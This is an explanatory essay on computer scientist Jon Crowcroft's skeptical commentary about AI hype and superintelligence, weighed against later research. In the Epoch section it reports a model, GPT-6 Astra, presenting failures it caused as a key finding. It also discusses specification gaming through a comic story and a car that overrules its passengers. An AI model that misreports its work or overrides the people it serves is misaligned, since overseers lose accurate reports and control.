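# Jon Crowcroft on AI hype and claims of imminent superintelligence

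## Who Jon Crowcroft is and how the commentary is written

Jon Crowcroft is a British computer scientist who works on computer networks and distributed systems, which are groups of machines that have to work together although none has complete information about the group. He has been the Marconi Professor of Communications Systems at the University of Cambridge since October 2001. He has also commented on artificial intelligence in blog posts and talks, most of them from 2023. His comments are usually ironic, and usually skeptical of both the idea that chatbots come anywhere near human intelligence and the fear that their successors could wipe out humanity.

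Crowcroft is known for his work on the internet. The Royal Society, in *Professor Jon Crowcroft FREng FRS*, credits him with developing the theory and practice of routing, the process of directing data across linked computers, and with work on satellite links that helps remote communities get broadband. It also names him as the founder of opportunistic networking, in which a device selects where to send data next from the connections it has at that moment. The University of Cambridge describes his approach to research as "build and learn".

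Crowcroft was programme chair at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, from 2016 to 2018, and some biographies still give him that post. His current title there is researcher-at-large, according to *Jon Crowcroft's Home Page*, which he last edited on 28 March 2026. He also sits on advisory boards for Matrix, an open standard for messaging between separately run servers, and for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank. His Cambridge research covers trustworthy digital infrastructure, cloud computing law and what he calls redecentralisation. He has spent years close to AI research, but large language models are not his field, so his claims about how they work are not those of a specialist.

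Network engineers used machine learning for decades without thinking of it as a mind. Crowcroft gave some examples in an August 2023 blog post. A radio receiver recovers what was sent from a noisy signal by choosing the message that makes the received signal most probable, a textbook statistical method. In internet congestion control, each computer sends faster until it gets a sign that the line is full, then slows down. Nobody calculates the right share for everyone, but together these small corrections solve an optimisation problem. Crowcroft compares the process to stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks.

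Someone with that background sees a language model as one more component, and first asks what it costs to run, how far to trust its output and whether anybody can find out why it failed. Crowcroft's slides for a talk in November 2023, *Systems*, discuss the typical problem of making a trained model forget one item, as data protection law may require, without retraining it from scratch. Governance is also part of the job, and in a note of 18 May 2023 he offered the internet as an example of a technology that the United States largely made and whose governance is "not bad at all". Long experience of this kind makes an engineer quick to spot an old technique under a new name, but it helps less if the new component starts doing things that none of the old ones could.

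### The spring of 2023

The commentary began in earnest about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that can write and answer questions because it was trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate by the bank UBS that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch, faster than any consumer application in history. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, cast doubt on the record by finding that the game Pokémon GO had grown faster. Korzekwa also traced the other famous figure, a million users in under a week, to a single tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but still judged ChatGPT's growth an outlier.

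The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, worried about propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Within days the organisers had to explain, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that they did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

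On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second document, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. At the time, the British government was promising a light touch and planned to leave AI to existing regulators. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, suspected that the statement was so short because that many people could not have agreed on a longer one.

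People in this debate often confuse three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at most of that work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. Views on when AGI will arrive don't settle views on its risks, since a person can expect it soon and see no existential risk, or think it remote and still want precautions. Crowcroft's own glossary, posted in June 2023, defines AGI as AI that approaches full human capability and adds that how far the technology has come is "a matter for debate". The glossary doesn't mention superintelligence, which became central to public argument later. For example, a Future of Life Institute statement of September 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists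 broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, and has drawn over 134,000 signatures.

### Posts, slides and a small conference

Most of what Crowcroft has written about AI hype and superintelligence is on his personal blog. The posts are short and full of typing errors, and he does not mark which ones are serious. In July 2023 he argued seriously for spreading publicly funded computing across British universities instead of concentrating it in a few national machines. Less than three weeks later he wrote that he could "see no downsides" to his proposal to rid London of pigeons and delivery drones by breeding a parcel-carrying hawk that looks like a pigeon and eats pigeons.

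Even the serious posts are not always consistent. The June glossary lists LLMs under generative AI, a type of AI that produces new data resembling what it was trained on. On 10 July, in a post mocking talk of existential threats, Crowcroft wrote that LLMs "are not AI, or even AGI". The glossary entry follows ordinary usage and the July line is a jab, so it would be unfair to treat either as a theory of intelligence. It is safer to give more weight to claims he repeats in different moods than to one-off rhetorical remarks.

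The slide decks are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that they come without the spoken text. Crowcroft and Grossman's slides for *Small data*, a talk of September 2023, list "Flu Trends" without explanation under a heading about signal and noise. Wendy Grossman, the journalist who gave the talk with him, supplied the explanation in her column, net.wars' *Small data* (2023). Google's attempt to track influenza through search queries went wrong because people were searching for flu when it was in the news. But the column is Grossman's account of a joint talk, introduced as what the two of them would "possibly" have said, so the wording is hers and some of the ideas may be too.

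They gave the talk at Gikii, an annual conference where lawyers and technologists use popular culture to think about law. A typical paper there asks how a real rule would work in a fictional world. Grossman describes one, in the columns collected with net.wars' *Beware the duck*, about European trademark law in the Star Trek universe, where rival claimants can keep travelling further back in time to register first. The example is silly, but it applies fairly to any system that rewards whoever files earliest. In 2023 generative AI replaced the usual television series as the main subject. Another paper that year, by Marvin van Bekkum, Tim de Jonge and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, followed a line of thought similar to Crowcroft's, comparing the AI risks of science fiction with privacy, discrimination and environmental damage.

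Crowcroft's blog posts relevant to AI run from 18 May to 4 December 2023, after the pause letter and before most of the models now in use existed. He kept giving talks on the subject and in 2026 produced a slide headed *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, so the end of the posts does not suggest that he lost interest or changed his mind. Only one published reply to him by name has come to light. It is a remark from the audience at Gikii, where Miranda Mowbray objected that personal language models would need standardised data formats and would be hard to provide at scale even then. Nearly all the other objections worth considering come from people who were responding to the general position and may never have read him.

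### The car that tells its passengers to walk

On 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, Crowcroft posted a few lines about self-driving cars. He does not mention the statement, so only the timing connects the two, but the post is a good example of how he uses jokes to make an argument.

Crowcroft calls applying the trolley problem to self-driving cars a blind alley. In the original thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on AI ethics adapted the puzzle to ask whom a car's software should hit if a crash is unavoidable. Crowcroft argues, in effect, that a car with a real moral compass would first block every vehicle with a human driver, because human error kills people on the roads every day. Then it would "stop and ask the passengers to get out and walk", because until energy is renewable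 and car factories are net zero, the trip itself adds to global heating. He predicts that the passengers would treat the car as commuters treat climate protesters, or as countries treat unwelcome foreigners.

The joke is a reductio that starts from the ethicists' premise that a car should act on moral reasons and applies it to the reasons that weigh most. Unavoidable crashes with a choice of victims are rare, while ordinary driving does harm all day, so a car that counted lives honestly would hardly bother with the trolley problem and would object to being a car. Nobody wants to buy such a car, so people who demand an ethical car want one that is ethical only within limits its owner finds convenient. The closing lines about protesters move the blame from the software to the public.

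Other posts support this reading. A day earlier, Crowcroft made a similar point without irony. Someone at a conference had proposed an AI to tell travellers at passport control that they were giving their fingerprints in the wrong order. He answered that the order does not matter, that the machine can easily tell a left hand from a right, and that AI should be an occasion to rethink a stupid process rather than automate it. In July he recommended self-driving cars and separate cycle lanes as a better way to make cycling safe than compulsory helmets, so he does not oppose the cars themselves. In December he argued that a machine carrying out instructions at a distance is still an instrument, and that the agency remains with its programmer. On that view a car cannot have a conscience, and anyone who asks for it to have one is excusing the manufacturer and the transport ministry from responsibility.

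The argument is good at putting the harm in proportion, but the conclusion it draws is weaker. A carmaker still has to write software that does something in a collision of that kind, even if such collisions account for only a small share of harm. The joke also leaves out an ordinary sort of morality. A taxi driver who worries about the climate may vote for better buses, but does not put a passenger out on the motorway, because the passenger decides whether to travel.

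That omission matters for the larger debate because, told seriously, the story is about a machine that is given a goal everyone approves of, saving lives, and works out that the best way to reach it is to take the roads away from people without asking. Many researchers on AI risk fear something close to this. Crowcroft sympathizes with the car because its calculations are correct. The researchers would reply that a machine able to overrule everyone when it is right can also do so when it is wrong.

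### An earlier story about machines with goals

Crowcroft had already played with the same idea at length in *The Emergent Property Market*, a spoof essay he wrote for a competition on science fiction and information law. The essay is undated, but its targets, which include blockchain and the Internet of Things, suggest that he wrote it before ChatGPT. Its official subject is intellectual property, but its plot is about machines doing things that nobody quite told them to do.

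A patent clerk notices applications that read like descriptions of things already operating in the world. Delivery drones need to know the weather to reach their next charging point. They become better forecasters than the Met Office, and when a forecast is wrong, they change the weather to match it. A robot teacher must not let pupils get stressed, so it does their homework. On a Californian highway, self-driving cars surround a man who insists on steering for himself and herd him south at exactly 55 miles per hour. A friend on the development team tells him that nobody programmed them to do this. The narrator explains that the cars "didn't really think" and that a random search for journeys that saved energy and lives had come to treat human drivers as an adversary.

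AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a system satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its makers did not intend. The drones are a clear example, because changing the world to match the forecast scores just as well as improving the forecast. At the end of the essay, the robots adopt a law that requires them to save the whole universe and conclude that intelligent life creates too much disorder. They let humanity die out in comfort by disabling its ability to reproduce "with kindness and soaps", and then switch themselves off.

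In a mock interview at the end, Crowcroft explains that he wrote the main text to show how ludicrous the hype about AI is, and the footnotes to do the same for blockchain. His impatience in 2023 therefore didn't come from unfamiliarity with the idea that a harmless goal, pursued far enough, could destroy the people who set it. He had met that idea in novels and written his own comic version. The story gives no reason why a real system could not behave like the drones, though a comic story hardly needs to. Anyone arguing that the danger is a red herring does need to give a reason, starting from what language models can do.

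## Whether language models are intelligent or useful

On 10 July 2023, Crowcroft wrote that large language models are "giant pattern matchers" and that the new chatbot was much like the old one with smoother patter. He made the remark in passing, in a post that ranks threats, and did not explain what a pattern matcher cannot do. A month later, he wrote that an LLM matches a prompt against an extensive database of training data and emits text that is "remarkably coherent, and frequently cogent".

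"Database" is a loose term for a language model, because a trained model has no library of documents to search. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives high probability to the words that actually came next, and the finished model works only from those numbers. They encode some passages almost word for word, but mostly they encode regularities, which can apply to new text. "Pattern matcher" is therefore accurate in a sense, but it implies no limit on what a model can do unless someone specifies which patterns it can't match.

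### Scholastic parrots

Crowcroft published a post called "scholastic parrots" on 20 November 2023. The title plays on "stochastic parrot", a critics' name for a language model, which implies that it recombines text without understanding it. He and a mentor had been discussing whether LLMs already amount to AGI, since they had "just passed the Turing test", and agreed that most of their own conversations with humans are pretty dumb as well. He argues that people can think hard but seldom do, because habit is quicker and usually more useful, and that smartness is therefore "heavy tailed".

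In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve, and a few cases account for much of the total. Citations are distributed this way, unlike height, where nobody is ten times the average. Crowcroft points out that most papers get less than one citation, while a few get tens of thousands. He also mentions Zipf's law, under which the item ranked *n* is about 1/*n* the size of the first. If the most cited paper in a field had 10,000 citations, the hundredth would have 100 and the ten-thousandth would have one.

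An LLM that learns from the Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, therefore learns mostly from text that "isn't even second class". Crowcroft distinguishes this from model collapse, in which models get worse by training on other models' output. Here the model is working properly and accurately reflects how most people write. An average person asking average questions will be unable to tell an LLM from an average human. But if Alan Turing were the human, and Shakespeare, Marie Curie and the philosopher Onora O'Neill asked the questions, Crowcroft suspects that the LLM would be "a miserable failure, like the rest of us". The difference is that the rest of us sometimes "actually engage our brains, which it cannot do".

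The premises are reasonable, but they do not show that a model trained on mediocre text must be mediocre. A language model estimates the probability of the next word given all the words before it, and those earlier words are evidence of who is writing. As an invented example, suppose that experts wrote one page in a thousand, and that a prompt contains a technical passage 10,000 times more likely to appear on an expert's page than on any other. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 10,000 gives odds of about 10 to 1 that an expert is writing, so the best prediction is usually whatever an expert would write next. A prompt can therefore lead a model to predict expert writing even when such writing is rare in the training data.

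A model trained only to predict text still depends closely on what people have written. Developers reduced that dependence by adding training on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable, even if such solutions are rare on the web or nobody has ever written one. Crowcroft was writing before this method became central to the leading models, but his argument requires human writing to limit what models can do, and the method removes that limit.

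Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, gives a more careful version of the low estimate in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. Tayyar Madabushi attributes the abilities of LLMs to memory, fluency and in-context learning, which means completing a task by following examples in the prompt. On this theory, models that got better at questions about social situations had only got better at following instructions. Unlike the pattern-matcher remark, the theory predicts where models should fail, namely at complex tasks without clear instructions.

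### The Turing test and average questions

In November 2023 it was too early to say that LLMs had passed the Turing test. In Turing's original version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. Judges had identified older LLMs in more than 90% of such trials. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first robust pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, gave each judge five minutes per trial and analysed 1,023 trials.

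Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that persona, it scored 36%. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 scored 56% with the persona and 38% without it. GPT-4o, tested only without the persona, scored 21%, slightly below the 23% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

Crowcroft was right about the average questions. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a chatbot abandon its instructions. He was less right about how judges identify a machine. Marie Curie might well catch an LLM, but perhaps because it knew too much about Shakespeare. Jones and Bergen found that judges also did well when they judged a witness human for not knowing something that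 any AI should know, so a model has to feign ignorance to pass.

A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar result, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Those are too few games to rule out that judges do somewhat better than chance.

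### Questions from the best minds

The open problems of mathematics are a decent substitute for Crowcroft's panel of geniuses, which nobody can assemble, because the best minds have already tried and failed to solve them. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. Turing used an early computer in Manchester to look for a counterexample in 1950. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, three years after "scholastic parrots".

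In a note that EconoTimes quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026), Alpöge wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." Claude is Anthropic's AI, and by Alpöge's account it was far ahead of him towards the end. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

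The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier relied even less on people. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* > 0. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows only as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). Since log log *n* grows more slowly than √(log *n*), this exponent eventually drops below *cn* however small *c* is. Anthropic then released its own refutation and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm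 with no human input.

These results have made Crowcroft's claim that a language model cannot do what people do when they engage their brains out of date. Calling it pattern matching no longer implies a limit. The results are also a problem for Tayyar Madabushi's view, since nobody had a solution to put in the prompt as an example. They do fit Crowcroft's picture of human intelligence as something that appears only occasionally, since OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in early October, but Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

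Specialists underestimated the technology as well. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic and was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he didn't imagine that models would find the proofs themselves within five years. But he believes AI will not come up on its own with the techniques needed to settle P versus NP, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After the Riemann proof, he told the blog's new readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect a solution soon.

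A brilliant result can also be useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new 3-SAT algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow expects no version of it will ever beat the method practical solvers already use.

### Ordinary work

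Evidence from office work supports Crowcroft's low opinion of LLMs more than evidence from mathematics does. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models met 65% of the requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

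The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, some of them newer, met the standard either. Of the two models in the title, Claude Fable 5.2 came closer, at about 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and went with their first attempts, which is close to what Crowcroft would have predicted.

But the overall pattern doesn't fit his theory well. He expected models to pass among average people but not among the best. Instead, models from the same year proved theorems that no one had been able to prove and produced office work that a competent colleague would send back. One likely reason is that a program can check a proof but can't reliably check whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Hong and colleagues did find that models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that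 call for judgment, which fits Tayyar Madabushi's theory fairly well.

The gap is also closing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. AI is improving at freelance work too, though it started from a much lower level. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often AI completes real commissions, such as architectural drawings and video, at least as well as a paid professional. The best rate has risen from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8%.

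### Smaller tools for running networks

Crowcroft's case for smaller tools does not depend on LLMs being stupid. In a post of 21 August 2023 on which kinds of AI a network operator could use, he recommended mostly statistics. His suggestions include the maximum likelihood methods that radio receivers have long used, as well as regression and similar simple techniques for performance figures and fault logs. A modest neural network can learn from past traffic how to spread the load across links. To diagnose faults, he likes causal inference, which tries to separate causes from correlations. If calls keep dropping on one model of phone, the phone may be faulty, or it may just be popular in a district with a failing mast. A good causal model can tell these apart and reveal factors the operators had not thought of.

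He wants these models to be small enough to explain. One method he names, SHAP, gives each input a share of the credit for an output by averaging the difference it makes when added to different combinations of the other inputs. Ten measurements from a router have 1,024 possible combinations, but a thousand-word prompt has 2^1,000, so anyone applying SHAP to an LLM has to approximate. An operator who can't find out why a model cut off a city will struggle to fix the model or say who is liable.

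Crowcroft's argument leaves LLMs only the human interface to the network. He could imagine one simplifying the commands that engineers type to configure equipment, though he thought a small model trained only on relevant text might do just as well. His preference for small tools inside the network still makes sense, since proving the Riemann hypothesis does not make a model cheaper to run or easier to audit. But restricting LLMs to the interface now looks too strict, because a model that is good at coding and data analysis can write those small, explainable tools without handling network traffic itself.

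Crowcroft expressed the same preference as a joke in a 2023 talk, *But what did AI ever do for us?* The title echoes the scene in Monty Python's *Life of Brian* in which a rebel asks what the Romans have ever done for his people and then has to concede the aqueduct, the roads and much else. Crowcroft first lists ten benefits of networks, from ordering pizza to search and rescue. Then he asks what AI has done "apart from" ten things, among them balancing energy grids, designing secure processors, modelling epidemics, keeping the network running while everyone worked from home and, tenth, targeting the advertising that pays for new networks. He credits machine learning with a great deal, but none of the ten is a chatbot, the product that had everybody talking about AI that year.

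In his *Systems* slides of 29 November 2023, Crowcroft says machine learning is "re-inventing wheels". Computers training a model together can work slightly out of step without spoiling the result, and distributed systems engineers already knew how to exploit this. Federated learning, in which separate sites share model updates but keep their data, reminds him of clustering and peer-to-peer file sharing. To make a model forget one item, he suggests borrowing differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single record and so leaves little to unlearn. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designer chooses a small ε. This protection usually reduces accuracy, and it cannot help with a model already trained without it.

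The charge is fair about the infrastructure but not about what it made possible, since no earlier distributed system could write an essay. Crowcroft's complaint about metrics, on the same slide, has held up better: "Perplexity is not your friend". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a score of ten is equivalent to choosing the next word from ten equally likely options. A model can score well and still make things up, so Crowcroft asked for measures of accuracy. Lean's proof checkers and Epoch's marking scheme both provide them, and models do superbly on one and disappointingly on the other.

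### Too many papers

By September 2025 Crowcroft was worried about what AI was doing to science. In *Scaling Science like Systems* (2025), he counts more than 10,000 AI papers a year, of which nobody can read more than 1%, or about two a week. He counts more than 50,000 on LLMs alone since 2017, when a paper introduced the transformer, the design they use. He suspects that researchers are splitting their results into ever smaller pieces, and under the heading "Wafer thin advances?" he asks "how many lives did an LLM save this year".

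The question is harder to answer than it looks. User numbers, exam scores and theorems don't help. A proper count would have to compare, for example, patients whose doctors used an LLM with similar patients whose doctors did not, and follow both groups long enough to see who died. The test is also harsh when applied within a single year, and most papers on computer networks would fail it too. It is a reasonable question to ask about the value of the fifty-thousandth paper on LLMs, but a low number would not show that the technology is useless.

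Crowcroft's remedy comes from network engineering. He writes "1984 internet broke&2024 science broke" and proposes to treat papers like traffic, with congestion control and the removal of duplicates. A similar idea has since appeared in theoretical computer science. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects AI to produce still more papers and recommends a statement in which a group of theory faculty ask hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards. This works like flow control, in which the receiver limits how much the sender transmits. The group also asks committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand their own papers.

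Crowcroft had also raised that concern, writing on one slide that science means knowledge, "as in what Human Know". The machine proofs of 2026 make it more pressing. Nobody is going to read 17 million lines of Lean, and although its checkers can establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, people still have to work out why. That work began on the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of OpenAI's announcement, when Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof that did not achieve the best bounds.

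## Whether talk of dangerous AI is a distraction

Crowcroft thinks fear of AI takes attention away from worse problems. He argued this in "Existential threads", a 10 July 2023 post that calls LLMs pattern matchers. He wrote, "People who like being in headlines are clutching at straws", then gave his own list of threats, with a size and a date for each.

| Source of the threat | What it threatens | Size | When |
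|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | Journalists who don't do their job | Tiny | Right now |
| Nuclear fusion | The fossil fuel industry | Modest | In 10 to 20 years |
| Quantum computers | Some old ciphers, which already have replacements | Minuscule | In 5 to 50 years, or never |
| Climate catastrophe | Everything | Total | Yesterday |

Much of Crowcroft's list is a joke about the word "threat". Fusion, for example, threatens oil companies because it might save the planet. Climate change is the only entry that endangers people in general. AGI is not on the list, and Crowcroft says only that AGIs "might happen if we survive all the above, or at least 3".

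The argument is incomplete because the list gives no size, date or probability for AGI, the one danger in dispute. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, to use an invented figure, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, about as many as in the Second World War. Anyone who leaves AGI off the list has to believe that the probability is far lower, and to explain why.

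The philosopher Huw Price defends this kind of reasoning in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. The worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People can abuse this principle by imagining a disaster big enough to make any scare look important, so the evidence for its probability matters a lot. In July 2023 Crowcroft's evidence was that LLMs only match patterns, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that a poor reason for confidence.

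### Old dangers in new machines

He gave a fuller argument on 21 September 2023, in a post called "dangerous AI piffle...". He begins by asking what a dangerous model would be. He suggests that E=mc² is one, because it leads to both nuclear power and atom bombs. Another example is the structure of DNA, which explains genetic damage but also lends itself to eugenics.

He then lists what would be "actually bad" in AI. A model that nobody can explain might give people false confidence in a scheme to cool the planet that does more harm than doing nothing. Attackers might extract people's personal data from a model, or break into insecure systems and shut down power, water and transport. Crowcroft calls these "the same old things" that engineers should have been fixing in all technology anyway. He concludes that "dangerous AI is a red herring" and that the real danger is distraction.

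The list does not fully support this conclusion. A botched attempt to cool the planet could kill a great many people, so Crowcroft is describing dangerous AI himself, but he rejects the idea that it needs its own category. That is reasonable for the dangers he names, since engineers know a good deal about testing critical software and protecting a water plant. But the list leaves out a system that works as built and pursues a goal nobody intended, which is the case that worries many AI risk researchers most. Crowcroft knew about this case, because he had written a comic essay about drones that change the weather to suit their forecasts.

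His example of an ordinary failure is the "trivial Excel error" that he says led Britain to impose austerity. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had grown by an average of −0.1% a year since the Second World War. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin redid the calculation in 2013 and got 2.2%. A spreadsheet formula had left out five countries, but that mistake accounted for only about 0.3 points of the 2.3-point difference. Most of the rest came from missing years of data and from giving each country equal weight, however many years its debt had been above 90%. New Zealand's single year of −7.6% counted as much as Britain's 19 years at an average of 2.4%.

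The error also did not cause austerity on its own. George Osborne cited the research shortly before he became chancellor, but David Cameron had promised an "age of austerity" in April 2009, before the paper came out. The example does show that people can put too much trust in a simple tool with no intelligence. It gives less support to Crowcroft's case for explainable models, because few programs are easier to explain than a spreadsheet, and outsiders still took three years to obtain this one and find the mistake.

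### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Researchers can test the claim about distraction, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome or, in the later experiments, how likely and serious the outcomes were.

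The items about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it slightly. One result, from the second experiment, favoured Crowcroft. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose participants thought AI much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

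This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and it doesn't show how ministers and research funders divide their time. Crowcroft also worried about attention to the climate, but Hoes and Gilardi's results are about attitudes to AI.

Extinction warnings reached governments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and that Yoshua Bengio, who had signed it, later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI. But attention to one danger need not come at the expense of another. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains about gaps in the law on sexual deepfakes, the profiling of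 prisoners and face recognition in public places. It says the government has focused on the economic growth AI might bring. If present harms are being neglected in Britain, hopes of growth look like a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

By 2026 sceptics were paying more attention to who gains from the warnings. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies fend off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise describes AI destroying humanity as a story that the industry itself has imposed. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that people whose money and support keep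 AI going should ask for more in return than a promised economic boost, now that the companies themselves call their products an existential danger.

Mittelstadt and Wachter's demand makes sense whether or not the warnings are true. The argument about motives is less conclusive. It may explain why a company publicises a risk, but it can't show that the risk is imaginary, and some of the people giving warnings don't work for AI companies. The comparison with tobacco is also awkward, because cigarette makers played down a danger that turned out to be real. A company that announces a danger in its own product invites regulation, which helps it only if the rules hurt its competitors more.

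### Misinformation and limited attention

Crowcroft also argued, on 19 June 2023, that generative AI would make little difference to misinformation, because there was never a shortage of lies. He said the scarce resource was "receiver bandwidth", the time people have to read, think and react, which advertising and politics already fill. Print, radio and television had spread false stories for more than a century without AI. He saw little evidence that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target political adverts, had made much difference. He thought the share of people who are easily swayed is small and depends on culture rather than the media.

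Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults took part, and those in the treatment groups discussed a political issue with one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on average, compared with a control group. In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

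The results support Crowcroft on targeting, since giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased its persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The results don't show whether the share of easily swayed people is fixed, because an average shift of 12 points could mean that everybody moved by 12 or that a fifth of people moved by 60 and the rest didn't move.

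Participants could stop talking to the AI after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A political campaign would first have to get voters to start a conversation, so Crowcroft's point still applies to unsolicited propaganda. It applies much less to a chatbot that people already consult, because it already has their attention when politics comes up.

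Crowcroft himself gave a reason to worry in a late addition to the "piffle" post. He pointed out that people judge a speaker's honesty partly from face and manner, which a chatbot does not have. They tend to assume the chatbot is serious, and so fall for bias and misinformation "far more easily" than they would with a person. He did not reconcile this with the June post.

### The machine as an instrument

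The view that AI brings only familiar engineering problems fits well with what Crowcroft wrote about autonomy on 4 December 2023. He imagined a "proxybot", a machine or person carrying out someone else's instructions at a distance. Its programmer cannot foresee every situation, so the instructions may include fallbacks or general principles for new ones. Crowcroft argues that even when the proxybot applies these by itself, "the instrument is still an instrument", and that distance in space or time does not reduce the programmer's agency. He allows an exception if the programmer and proxybot agreed to transfer agency, but asks how anybody would know they had done so.

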